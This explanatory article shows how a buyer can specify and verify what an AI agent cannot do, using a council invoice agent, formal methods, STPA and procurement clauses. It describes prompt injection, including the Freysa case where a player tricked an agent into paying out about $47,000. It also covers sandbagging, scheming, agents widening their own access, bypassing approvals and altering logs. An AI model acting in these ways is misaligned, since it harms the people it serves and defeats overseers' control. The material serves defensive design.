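# Specifying and verifying what a deployed AI system is unable to do

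## What it means to say an AI system cannot do something

An inability requirement, also known as a negative capability specification, is a requirement that an AI system be unable to do some named thing, such as release a payment, send files outside the organisation or write a working cyberattack. Most purchase requirements describe what a product must do, which a demonstration can show, but no demonstration can show that a system is unable to do something. A supplier can meet an inability requirement in two ways. An access limit restricts what the system can reach or operate, regardless of the AI's knowledge or goals, while capability removal makes the AI itself lack the skill. The two methods require different evidence, and sales material tends not to distinguish them from each other or from weaker promises.

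### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained network at the core of an AI product, a very large set of numerical weights that only turns text or images into an output, usually more text. The system is the model plus its tools, credentials, data, software and settings. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example of why the difference matters. A model may have no hacking skill, yet the system gains some, with no change to the weights, once its standing instructions include the documentation for a piece of hacking software.

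A tool is software that a model operates by writing a request in a set format; the surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop. If a user wants a summary of what recent emails said about an event, the agent searches the mailbox, reads what it finds and writes a file, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Mail servers and banks require proof of identity, so the agent carries credentials, typically secret keys or tokens. Anyone who holds a credential can do whatever the service allows the credential's owner to do. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to confine a program's effects.

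Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. An invoice, also written by an outsider, could carry a similar line. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. David C therefore thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed, and he advises builders to constrain what the system can do instead of relying on keeping hostile text away from the model.

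### The council's invoice agent

Suppose a city council buys an agent for its accounts office. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches them to purchase orders and drafts payments, and a finance officer approves each draft before payment. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a similar product, which watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, identifies the supplier and drafts the purchase invoice for a human supervisor, but does not match orders. The Payables Agent moves through the pages of the accounting program much as a human user would, and the AI chooses each step from what is on the screen instead of following steps a programmer fixed in advance. This flexibility makes such a product useful, but it also means that nobody can list beforehand everything the agent might try.

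The council writes five inability requirements:

- A: the agent cannot release a payment.
- B: the agent cannot change a supplier's bank details.
- C: the agent cannot send council data outside a list of named systems.
- D: the agent cannot change its own permissions.
- E: the agent's model cannot write working software exploits, that is, code that takes advantage of a flaw to break into a system.

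A to D concern what the system can reach, while E concerns what the model knows how to do. E is included because processing invoices doesn't require the skill it covers, and an agent manipulated by a malicious invoice could use that skill against the council's own network.

### Four claims about one payment

A supplier who tells the council that the agent "cannot release payments" may mean that the agent has no access to the release function, that the model is unable to use it, that the model refuses to use it, or that the contract forbids its use. Only the first two are inabilities. Suppose all four claims are true on the day of delivery. The agent's account has no release right at the bank, the model has never been exposed to the bank's payment format and cannot compose a valid order, it declines when a user asks it to pay someone, and the contract prohibits the agent from releasing payments.

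Each of these claims can fail while the others hold. If an administrator gives the agent's account the finance officer's role during a month-end backlog, the access claim becomes false, but the model still cannot compose a payment order. If the supplier loads the bank's manual into the agent's document store, the model gains that ability, but the bank rejects its orders because the account still lacks the right to make them. If hidden text in an invoice leads the model to attempt a payment, it no longer refuses, but the attempt fails because it still lacks both the ability and the access. The contractual claim fails if the clause prohibits "posting invoices" but omits payments, though this doesn't change what the agent is able to do. If the contract does prohibit payments but the other three claims have all failed, the council loses the money and has a strong claim for damages.

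A model good enough to process invoices can probably learn to use a payment form from its documentation, so requirement A depends almost entirely on the model's lack of access rather than its lack of ability.

In November 2024, a game called Freysa showed how a safeguard that relies on refusal alone can fail. Freysa was an agent with a prize pool, tools that could pay it out, and instructions never to do so. Players paid for each message they sent, and Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 195 players and 482 messages. The news site The Decoder reported that the winner posed as an administrator, redefined the agent's "approveTransfer" function as one that handled incoming payments, and announced a $100 deposit. The agent approved the deposit and so paid out about $47,000. Later models may well see through that message, but the refusal had held 481 times and the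 player needed it to fail only once. If the agent's account had lacked the right to transfer money, the same message would have confused the model but no money would have been lost. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model never to do something gives a statistical assurance, which depends on the inputs the model meets, and that if a safeguard works 99% of the time, an attacker will look for the other 1%.

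Product documents often put claims about a system's behaviour next to claims about its access. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that the agent "never" posts invoices automatically and "can't exceed the permissions granted to it". The first claim describes behaviour, and would also be true of an agent that had permission to post invoices but was instructed to wait. The second describes access, but a buyer has to know what the permissions are to learn what it rules out. According to Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent*, the default permission set restricts the agent to what it needs for invoice processing, but an administrator can add other sets. A council officer reading the second claim would want to know which sets the agent's account has now and who can add more.

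The safety literature uses "inability" more narrowly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for what a system could not do even with every safeguard removed. It uses "control" for cases where safeguards prevent the act, and "trustworthiness" for cases where the system could act but consistently behaves well. By these definitions, the council's agent is under control, because it is locked out of the release function. A buyer can still fairly call it unable to release a payment, on the understanding that this is true only while the lock is in place.

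### What the system could come to do

A system's access can change, sometimes because of what the system itself does. Sharkey and colleagues account for this by defining three kinds of capability in terms of affordances, which are the tools, permissions, data sources and connections that let a system act. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any possible set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do after using those affordances to obtain more. A chatbot saved in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse but no contextual capabilities. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web can find an online calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability.

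The council's agent very likely has the absolute capability to release a payment. Whether it has the contextual capability depends on its account's rights, which someone can look up. Working out what it can reach takes longer. The agent might be able to edit its own role. It might email the finance system's administrator with a plausible request for a wider role, or leave a note in a shared folder where a second agent with release rights will read it and act. If any of these routes is open, requirement A is true now but may not stay true. Requirement D blocks the most direct route, and without it requirements A, B and C would describe little more than the agent's initial state.

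*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) expects that one way a highly advanced future system might get more access is by manipulating poorly informed users into giving it. The playbook also distinguishes affordances, such as the agent's connection to the bank, from permissions, such as the right to release money through that connection. The distinction matters less for the council, because removing either one stops the payment.

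A route does not have to depend on any cunning in the model, either. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical but ordinary scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action was taken under a trusted identity.

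Calling an action "unauthorised" can obscure whether the system is able to perform it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish the tools that an agent can invoke from the actions that policy allows it to take. An agent may be able to release payments without having the authority to do so. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluators examine both what the agent did and the unauthorised effects that remain possible, which are what an inability requirement concerns.

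### Why a design can sometimes prove absence

Computer scientists studied what rights an account could eventually obtain long before AI agents existed. No algorithm can answer this question for every possible permission system. But where permissions change only by a few fixed rules, such as one account passing on a right it holds, a program can answer it quickly. The council's configuration can be this kind of system. It is a finite list of accounts, rights and connections that people wrote down, and an engineer can search it for any path from the agent to the release function. If there is no path, the agent cannot reach the function however capable the model is, provided that the list is complete and the software enforces it.

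Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, built a checker on this principle. It represents an agent's task and its actions so far as a graph, in which the points are data sources, tools and destinations and the lines are dependencies between them, including flows of data. A label such as "secret" spreads along the data flows from any source that carries it, unless a trusted cleaning step removes it. Before each action that has outside effects, a solver tests the graph against rules such as this one:

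∀v ¬(H(v, secret) ∧ A(v, send))

Under this rule, no point v in the graph may both hold secret data and have the right to send to the network. This is close to the council's requirement C. If granting the right would break the rule, the solver returns the path that violates it and a gateway blocks the action.

The proof covers every path in the graph, but it depends on three assumptions about the world outside the graph. Every relevant action must pass through the gateway, the software behind the gateway must never do more than its grant allows, and the translation of the policy into logic, including the rules for cleaning data, must be correct. FAVA also uses a language model to turn the written task into the structured description used to build the graph, and its guarantee begins only after that step. In 801 test cases, it made 76 wrong decisions. Sixty-nine blocked something legitimate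 and seven let a violation through, presumably because the graph or the policy had missed something, since the solver's step is sound.

A single account with fixed rights leaves less room for such mistakes than FAVA's changing tasks do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, argues that the code that enforces a policy is a small part of any agent, so verifying that code gives assurance about a much larger system with many parts that nobody can verify.

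### Why a learned ability is different

A trained model's skills are stored somewhere in its weights and nobody has listed them, so the usual way to find out about a skill is to give the model tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a definition from the philosophical literature under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". So when a model fails a test, it may lack the skill, it may not have tried in the relevant sense, or the testers may have set it up badly.

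Poor test set-up can make an AI system appear far less capable than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error). When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound.

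Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that better set-up alone cannot close this gap. Every agent, whether a model or the person testing it, fails to tell some inputs apart and must respond to those inputs in the same way. If a model draws every distinction its tester draws, and knows which inputs the tester can tell apart, it can answer as a cruder model would without the tester being able to detect it. If the model instead cannot separate two inputs that the tester can, a tester who tries both will notice that it responds to them in the same way. Testing can thus establish that a model draws a distinction, but cannot establish that it fails to draw one unless the tester assumes that the model is cooperating. The theorem is about telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for an ability, and it is no evidence that any model on sale is hiding a skill. But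 the supplier's case must still include the assumption of cooperation, however many tests the supplier runs.

Examining a model's internals might one day show what it cannot do better than testing it from the outside. Sharkey and colleagues point out that if researchers could see that a network held no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it would be unable to explain how to make a bioweapon. Sharkey and colleagues judged the methods of their time inadequate for making such claims confidently. Mahran shows that an internal probe has the same weakness as an outside tester whenever it gives the same reading for states that the model distinguishes.

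Requirement E therefore needs an argument made of test results and stated assumptions. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for this ability. It breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into claims about particular attackers and targets, and then into statements that a test can check, such as that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks in finding software flaws. Each step has a place to list reasons it might be mistaken, such as test tasks that poorly represent a real attack.

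## Writing a requirement that can be tested

A supplier might promise the council that "the system will not make unauthorised payments", but no test could prove this false because the wording is too ambiguous. "Will not" could mean that the system refuses to make such payments or that it lacks the access to make them. "Make" could mean drafting a payment or releasing one, and "unauthorised" does not specify who authorises what. A testable version starts with the harm the council wants to avoid, then specifies the effect that would cause it and the conditions under which the system must be unable to produce that effect.

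### From a harm to a forbidden action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used by safety engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries, covers the first two steps. It looks for the causes of accidents in interactions between the parts of a system, including its human operators, as well as in broken components. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from losses and then lists hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Each hazard is then inverted to give a constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "aircraft must maintain minimum separation standards". The handbook warns against using words such as "unsafe" or "unintended" in a hazard, because the hazard is meant to define those words, and "unauthorised" has the same flaw.

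For the council, the loss is public money paid to the wrong party. The hazard is that money leaves a council account when no finance officer has approved paying that amount to that payee, and the constraint is that this must not happen. The constraint covers the whole payment process, including the officer and the bank, and doesn't include a method of enforcement. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving the solution out at this stage, since naming one early can lead people to overlook a better one.

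The analyst then draws a diagram of who can give which commands to whom. The agent creates drafts, the officer approves them, the finance system sends approved payments to the bank, and an administrator assigns roles. A command can cause a hazard in four ways: someone fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lets it run too long or stop too soon. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) writes one resulting rule as "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E", where E is the context that makes the command dangerous.

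That context determines whether the council needs an inability requirement. Drafting a payment is dangerous only in some cases, such as when the bank account on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier record, so the agent keeps the command and something has to check each use. Releasing a payment is dangerous whenever the agent does it, because the council wants an officer to decide every time. The *STPA Handbook* notes that engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. The council can therefore ask the supplier to leave out the release command, which is requirement A. The same exercise shows that A does not prevent every loss. If an officer approves a draft that carries a fraudster's account number, the council loses the money even though the agent released nothing. Requirement B prevents some of these losses, and checking each draft against the supplier record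 would prevent more.

Starting from the loss also avoids assuming who or what will cause it. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise was that a scheming model would need the stealth of a top human. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, counters with the case of the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012 the firm deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The loss required no stealth, because the code already had a privileged route to the market and the ordinary controls failed. A council that asked only for an agent "unable to deceive finance officers" would not be protected against such a mistake.

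STPA has only recently been applied to AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend it for analysing AI agents, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the most advanced AI systems, again by inverting hazards to get constraints.

### The parts of the requirement

A complete requirement has eight parts: a baseline, an effect, a resource, the parties who may be trying, the mechanism, a tolerance, the evidence owed and a period of validity. Even careful authors leave some out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found DeepMind's argument unusually explicit, but the reviewers could not tell what counted as "severe harm" and had to adopt their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They also could not tell whether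 "AI model" meant the network alone or included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" might extend to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The baseline is the recorded model version, tools, permissions and settings that a test result applies to. Without this record, a supplier can test one configuration and deliver another.

The effect is an outcome in the world, whatever tool produces it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including ones "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If requirement A banned only the function called "release payment", the agent might still add an item to a payment batch that goes out automatically overnight.

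The requirement also has to describe the effect at a workable level of detail. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, while very general rules may be impossible for software to enforce. If an agent works through screens, as Microsoft's does, a ban on clicking "Release" would fail as soon as an update renamed the button. A program can detect a payment instruction arriving at the bank, and that instruction stays the same when the screens change.

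The resource is what the effect acts on, such as every council bank account or only the main one.

The parties who may attempt the act have very different starting points. An ordinary user can type requests, and an insider may be able to change roles. Someone who injects text has no login but can influence what the model attempts. The model may also attempt the act itself, by mistake or otherwise. Someone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model and discard every safeguard around it. That last party hardly matters for A, because the weights give no access to a bank account, but is the hardest to withstand for E. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind and state their assumptions. It also advises turning rules about people into rules about the system. For example, "users are not allowed to" carry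 out cyberattacks with the model becomes "safeguards must prevent" users from doing so.

A requirement should name the mechanism that makes the effect impossible, either an access limit or capability removal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It separates those that rely on design or configuration controls from those that rely on limits intrinsic to the model. The distinction is useful, but the paper counts trained refusal as an intrinsic limit, which puts the weakest promise a buyer can get in the same category as the strongest, a model that could not cause serious harm however anyone modified it. A requirement should therefore also state that refusal does not count.

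The tolerance is either a rate of failure or an amount of effort that the system must withstand. A rate suits accidents but not attacks, because attackers look for inputs that make the system fail. For attacks, the council can instead specify effort, such as how many insiders would have to collude or how much money someone would have to spend on retraining.

The supplier must hand over evidence, and the mechanism determines which evidence is needed. The period of validity needs an end date and a list of events that end it sooner. Under DeepMind's approach, if one model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will too. Reviewers objected that developers are working to improve some of these skills because they also make the product more useful. They wanted the argument to include a description of the behaviour that, if observed,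 would invalidate it.

### Requirement A in full

With all eight parts filled in, the supplier's promise about unauthorised payments might become:

- Baseline: the invoice agent with the model version, tools, roles and settings in Annex 1.
- Effect: the agent cannot cause a bank or card provider to receive an instruction to move council money, or alter an approved instruction, unless a finance officer has approved that amount to that payee. This includes batches, standing orders and refunds.
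- Resource: every account in the council's name.
- Parties: any user of the agent, anyone whose text the agent reads, any single administrator, and the model itself.
- Mechanism: an access limit. The agent's account has no right to approve or release payments, the agent cannot obtain an officer's or a bank's credentials, and changing a role takes two administrators. Refusal by the model does not count.
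- Tolerance: no successful release in any number of attempts, unless two administrators collude.
- Evidence: a full export of roles and connections, a search of that export for any path to release, and a log of release attempts that engineers make directly with the agent's credentials.
- Validity: twelve months, or until anything in Annex 1 changes.

The engineers use the agent's credentials directly because, if they relied on the model and it declined to try, a missing control would look like a working one. The council knows that the collusion exception is a weakness and accepts it. Contract remedies for a breach can refer to each part of the requirement separately.

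### What a monitor can stop

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one. It knows what has happened so far, but not what will happen later or what would have happened in a different run. Schneider proved that such a monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that a run breaks at an identifiable moment, after which nothing can repair the breach. In symbols, a set Γ of acceptable runs is a safety property if, for every run σ,

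σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run and τ is any continuation. If a run is unacceptable, there is some step i after which no continuation can make it acceptable.

Requirement A fits this definition because the breach happens when an unapproved instruction is sent to the bank. B and D fit too, because changing a supplier's bank details or a permission is a single act. A separate monitor can enforce each rule, and running the monitors together enforces all of them. A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but it must also observe every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and be protected from interference by the program.

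"The agent drafts a payment for every valid invoice" is not a safety property, because however long an invoice has waited, the agent might still get to it. Adding a deadline of two working days makes it clear when the rule has been broken, but a monitor still can't enforce it. The monitor can block harmful actions, but it can't make the agent draft the payment or stop time from passing. Schneider makes the same point about time, using a rule that limits how long a user can wait for a resource.

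A monitor also cannot enforce a failure rate. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a limit on mean response time over all of a system's runs. Whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Similarly, a single misread invoice cannot violate the requirement "the agent misreads fewer than one invoice in a thousand", so the council has to estimate that rate from a sample.

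### Requirement C and what outsiders can infer

Requirement C, that the agent cannot send council data outside a list of named systems, contains two conditions. The first is that the agent connects only to systems on the list, which is a safety property that a firewall can enforce. But the council's mail server is on the list, and it will deliver to any address. The second is that people outside the council cannot learn confidential data from what the agent sends them.

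*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent disclosing private information with no attacker involved. A user adds an appointment at a sexual health clinic to a calendar, where it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague to explain, disclosing the appointment. The agent was right to email the colleague, but the email should not have mentioned the appointment. Doshi and colleagues propose a rule that a program can check: every email must exclude data that is private from its recipient.

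Some leaks would pass even that check. Suppose the council keeps secret the amount above which an invoice needs a second approval, and the agent tells suppliers either "received" or "received, under further review". A supplier who submits invoices for £9,000, £9,900 and £10,100 can narrow down the limit by comparing the replies, even though no reply states it.

Computer scientists call the absence of such leaks noninterference. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, T is the set of all runs a system can produce, and

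∀t ∈ T ∃t′ ∈ T: secret inputs(t′) = none ∧ public events(t′) = public events(t)

For every run, there must be another run that has no secret inputs and looks identical to an outsider. Whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs exist, so a monitor cannot check this from a single run. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of runs "hyperproperties". *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the formal languages that researchers have since developed for specifying and checking them.

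The definition assumes a deterministic system, but a language model's output is usually partly random. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, since both 0 and 1 are always possible. But if the three choices are equally likely, the output matches the secret two times in three, so an observer who sees enough outputs will learn it. A stricter version that always outputs the secret bit violates the policy, even though it does nothing the original could not do. Restricting a system can therefore make it violate this policy, whereas it can never make a system violate a safety property such as A that it already satisfied.

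In practice, a monitor can enforce a cruder rule that implies the one the council wants. "No network traffic after reading a file" prevents leaks of file contents through later traffic, but it would also prevent the agent from ever answering a supplier about an order it had looked up. A workable C has two clauses:

- C1: the agent cannot connect to any system outside Annex 2. The mechanism, tolerance and evidence follow the pattern of A.
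- C2: the agent answers each invoice at a fixed hour with one of the four messages in Annex 3, adding only the invoice number from the supplier's own document. Nothing else that a supplier receives depends on council records.

Choosing among four messages reveals at most two bits of information per invoice. A supplier can accumulate those bits over many invoices, so the council must also limit the number of replies a supplier may receive, or reduce the four messages to one. The evidence for C2 comes from paired runs. Engineers repeatedly submit the same invoice against two sets of council records that differ only in a secret, then check whether the replies differ by more than Annex 3 permits.

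### Requirement E and the model's own ability

A filter that blocks exploit code might stop the agent from delivering it, but E is about what the model can do without the filter. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct evidence of such an inability, which comes from testing the action itself, from indirect evidence, which comes from showing that the model lacks a skill the action is assumed to require. Indirect evidence is only as strong as that assumption. Both kinds of test can mislead if the model sandbags, meaning that it performs below its ability.

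The template by Goemans and colleagues describes the effect in terms of an attacker, a route to harm and a target. They choose the easiest combinations, reasoning that a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. In the council's case, the attacker is someone with little technical skill who hides text in an invoice, the route is the agent writing and using an exploit, and the target is the council's network. Goemans and colleagues also allow for tests in which people work with the model, but the council's agent would act alone, so an automated test fits better.

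Requirement E might read: "The model in Annex 1, with no filter or monitor around it, cannot produce a working exploit for any task in Annex 4. This holds after an outside team has spent 20 working days trying to get its best performance and £10,000 on further training. The result lapses after six months, or as soon as a new technique substantially raises the scores of comparable models." The council would set the figures, and the number of tasks depends on the failure rate it will tolerate. Requirement E specifies a level of effort where requirement A specified a flat zero. The expiry terms also differ, because A stays met as long as the configuration stays the same, whereas E can fail with no change to the system if someone outside finds a better way to use the model.

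Few suppliers could honestly sign this, because an invoice product built on a current general-purpose model probably has much of the skill. The council could insist on a narrower model. It could also drop E and require that the agent have no means of running code or reaching other machines. The requirement would then again be about the agent's access rather than its skill.

### Prohibitions and allowlists

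All five requirements prohibit something, but a list of prohibitions is a poor way to meet them because anything its author forgets stays possible. An allowlist permits only what it lists, so a forgotten item causes an inconvenience instead of a breach. It can still fail when an entry is too broad, as with the mail server, or out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a neglected allowlist can give an agent more access than anyone intended.

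Permitted items can also combine to produce a forbidden effect. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which injected instructions led an agent to read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. Reading and publishing were both normal uses of its tools. The council therefore needs the prohibition as well as the allowlist, so that it can check the allowlist against the prohibition. To show how such a check might work, Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of their calendar agent and had a program examine every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found that private data could reach an outside email address if the agent had no restrictions. After restrictions were added, it found no violation, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The check covered a simplified description of an agent, so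 a real agent would also need correct labels on its data and software that enforces the same rules.

The scheme blocks some data flows outright, requires some, allows others without asking, and sends the remaining doubtful ones to a person. For the council, C1 belongs with the outright blocks, and a draft to a supplier's newly changed bank account goes to a person.

### The cost of forbidding too much

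An agent that is switched off meets all five requirements. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces a looser one, but may forbid harmless runs and, in the extreme case, forbids every run. The council should therefore pair its inability requirements with a performance requirement, such as drafting correct payments for 95% of valid invoices within one working day, and test both on the same baseline. Otherwise a supplier can pass the performance test by turning off the restrictions it used to pass the inability tests.

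Wrongful blocks can be common even in careful designs, and they made up most of the FAVA checker's errors. Asking a person to confirm each doubtful action instead also causes problems, because people who get frequent requests learn to approve them without reading. Doshi and colleagues would prompt users only when a decision could lead to an actual loss. Requirement A relies on the finance officer reading what they approve, and an officer who has to confirm every file the agent opens will probably pay less attention to the screen that shows where the money is going.

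Staff who find the agent too restricted will look for ways around the limits. They may forward invoices to an unapproved chatbot, lend the agent an officer's login, or ask an administrator for a wider role until the backlog clears. Any of these could undo a restriction that passed every test at delivery. The council can make them less likely by naming a person who can grant a specific extra permission for a fixed time, with a record of the grant and a fresh check of any requirement it affects.

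## What contracts and procurement rules can require

Once the council has written its requirements, it needs a supplier to agree to them, and standard contract terms help only partly. The procurement rules and model clauses that governments have published for AI mostly cover what a supplier may do with the buyer's data, how truthful a model's outputs should be and what documentation the supplier must provide. They seldom require that a system be unable to do something. Some do give the buyer rights that an inability requirement depends on, such as the right to test the system and to be told about changes to it.

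### The US government's standard clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for US federal agencies. In 2026 it published drafts of a standard clause for AI contracts, numbered 552.239-7001, in March and June, and released the final text in the autumn. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation. The rulemaking will include another round of public comment, so the wording could change again.

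The three versions differ in ways that matter to a buyer borrowing from them. For the March version, this comparison uses the text itself, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). For the June draft, it uses a law firm's account, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and for the final clause, it uses the Wiley alert and Will's report.

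| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | A large language model processes government data | A language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data |
| Suppliers it reaches | Anyone who provides the AI system, through the main contractor | Four defined roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
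| Suspension of use | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Supplier pays, up to a cap, if it fails to fix the problem after written notice | Supplier pays up to 25% of the affected order |

Both drafts banned suppliers from training models on government data. This ban is a promise about conduct, not an inability requirement. The supplier has to hold the data to run the service, so an engineer could still copy it into a training set, and the buyer would probably never find out. Other duties in the March draft came closer to an access limit. Suppliers had to use access controls to keep government data separate from other customers' data, log every time a person viewed it, and show the government those logs. The council could also require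 that the supplier's training systems have no credentials for the store that holds council data, with an export of the store's access list as evidence.

The March draft also included a rule that worked against some restrictions, stating that the AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The digital rights group EFF objected that companies would have to disable their safety guardrails whenever these interfered with a government request. The rule was slightly narrower than that, since it did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A refusal trained into the model could probably have stayed, while a filter around the model might have had to be removed. A model that had never learned to write exploits would not have broken the rule, because it would be unable to do the task rather than refusing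 to do it. GSA dropped the rule in June, as Wiley reported in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Buyers who copy from the March text should leave the rule out, because a supplier could cite it as a reason to remove a filter the buyer wanted.

### Who is bound and what the buyer can inspect

The June draft divided suppliers into four roles. A developer trains the underlying model, a system operator hosts and runs it, a system integrator configures it for a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished application. One company can fill several roles. These roles help the council work out which supplier can keep which promise. The integrator and the service provider decide which tools the invoice agent has, so requirements A to D depend largely on them and on the council's own administrators. Requirement E depends on the developer.

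GSA removed the four definitions from the final clause. The clause's obligations now pass down to subcontractors that process, transmit or handle government data, much as the chip company Nvidia had asked. In comments that Will quotes, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This approach suits requirement C, which is about data, but works poorly for requirement E. A developer that licenses its weights to a hosting company may never handle the buyer's data, so the obligations appear not to reach it, even though only the developer knows what went into the model's training.

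The June draft also stated that a contractor need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring read this as a response to industry concerns about the March draft, which had no such protection. For requirements A, B and D, the buyer has almost no use for the weights. Engineers need the list of roles and connections, and credentials to test them. Source code can matter more, because the software that enforces a limit is part of the case that the limit holds, and a supplier could call that software a trade secret.

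The exemption weakens requirement E most. This requirement allows an outside team to spend money on further training to see whether a missing skill returns cheaply. The team needs either the weights or a service through which outsiders can train a copy of the model, so a supplier could sign requirement E and then use the exemption to prevent the test. To avoid this, the supplier could keep the weights on its own premises while an independent laboratory named in the contract directs the training there and reports only the results.

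### Guidance from the security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published guidance on AI agents in May 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it refers more often than GSA's clause to what a system should be unable to do, and a buyer can turn several of its recommendations into contract terms.

The agencies advise organisations to give an agent clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. A supplier could meet that requirement with one line in the model's instructions, which would only ask the model to refuse. The agencies separately recommend hard constraints, such as deny lists, policies that the programming interface enforces, and limits that the agent cannot override. A contract should require these by name. The agencies also want agents restricted to an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks that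 each remains secure. Specifying versions is useful because a tool that can only read supplier records may later gain the ability to edit them under the same name.

The agencies would bar agents from changing their own rights or delegating tasks without approval, but they make an exception for "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". It is unclear whether this exception covers only delegation or also lets an agent widen its own rights. Requirement D should have no such exception, because an agent that could give itself the release right for an hour could empty an account in that time, and recording the grant would not prevent it.

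Two other recommendations protect the controls around the agent. The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise the council's agent could classify a payment as routine and bypass the finance officer. The agent should also have no write access to its logs, because it could then alter the council's evidence about attempted payments.

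The agencies also recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that could release payments would not meet that recommendation. Removing its permission to release payments lowers the risk, but supplier bank details are still sensitive, so a cautious reader of the guidance might not buy the agent at all.

### Budget-office memoranda and European rules

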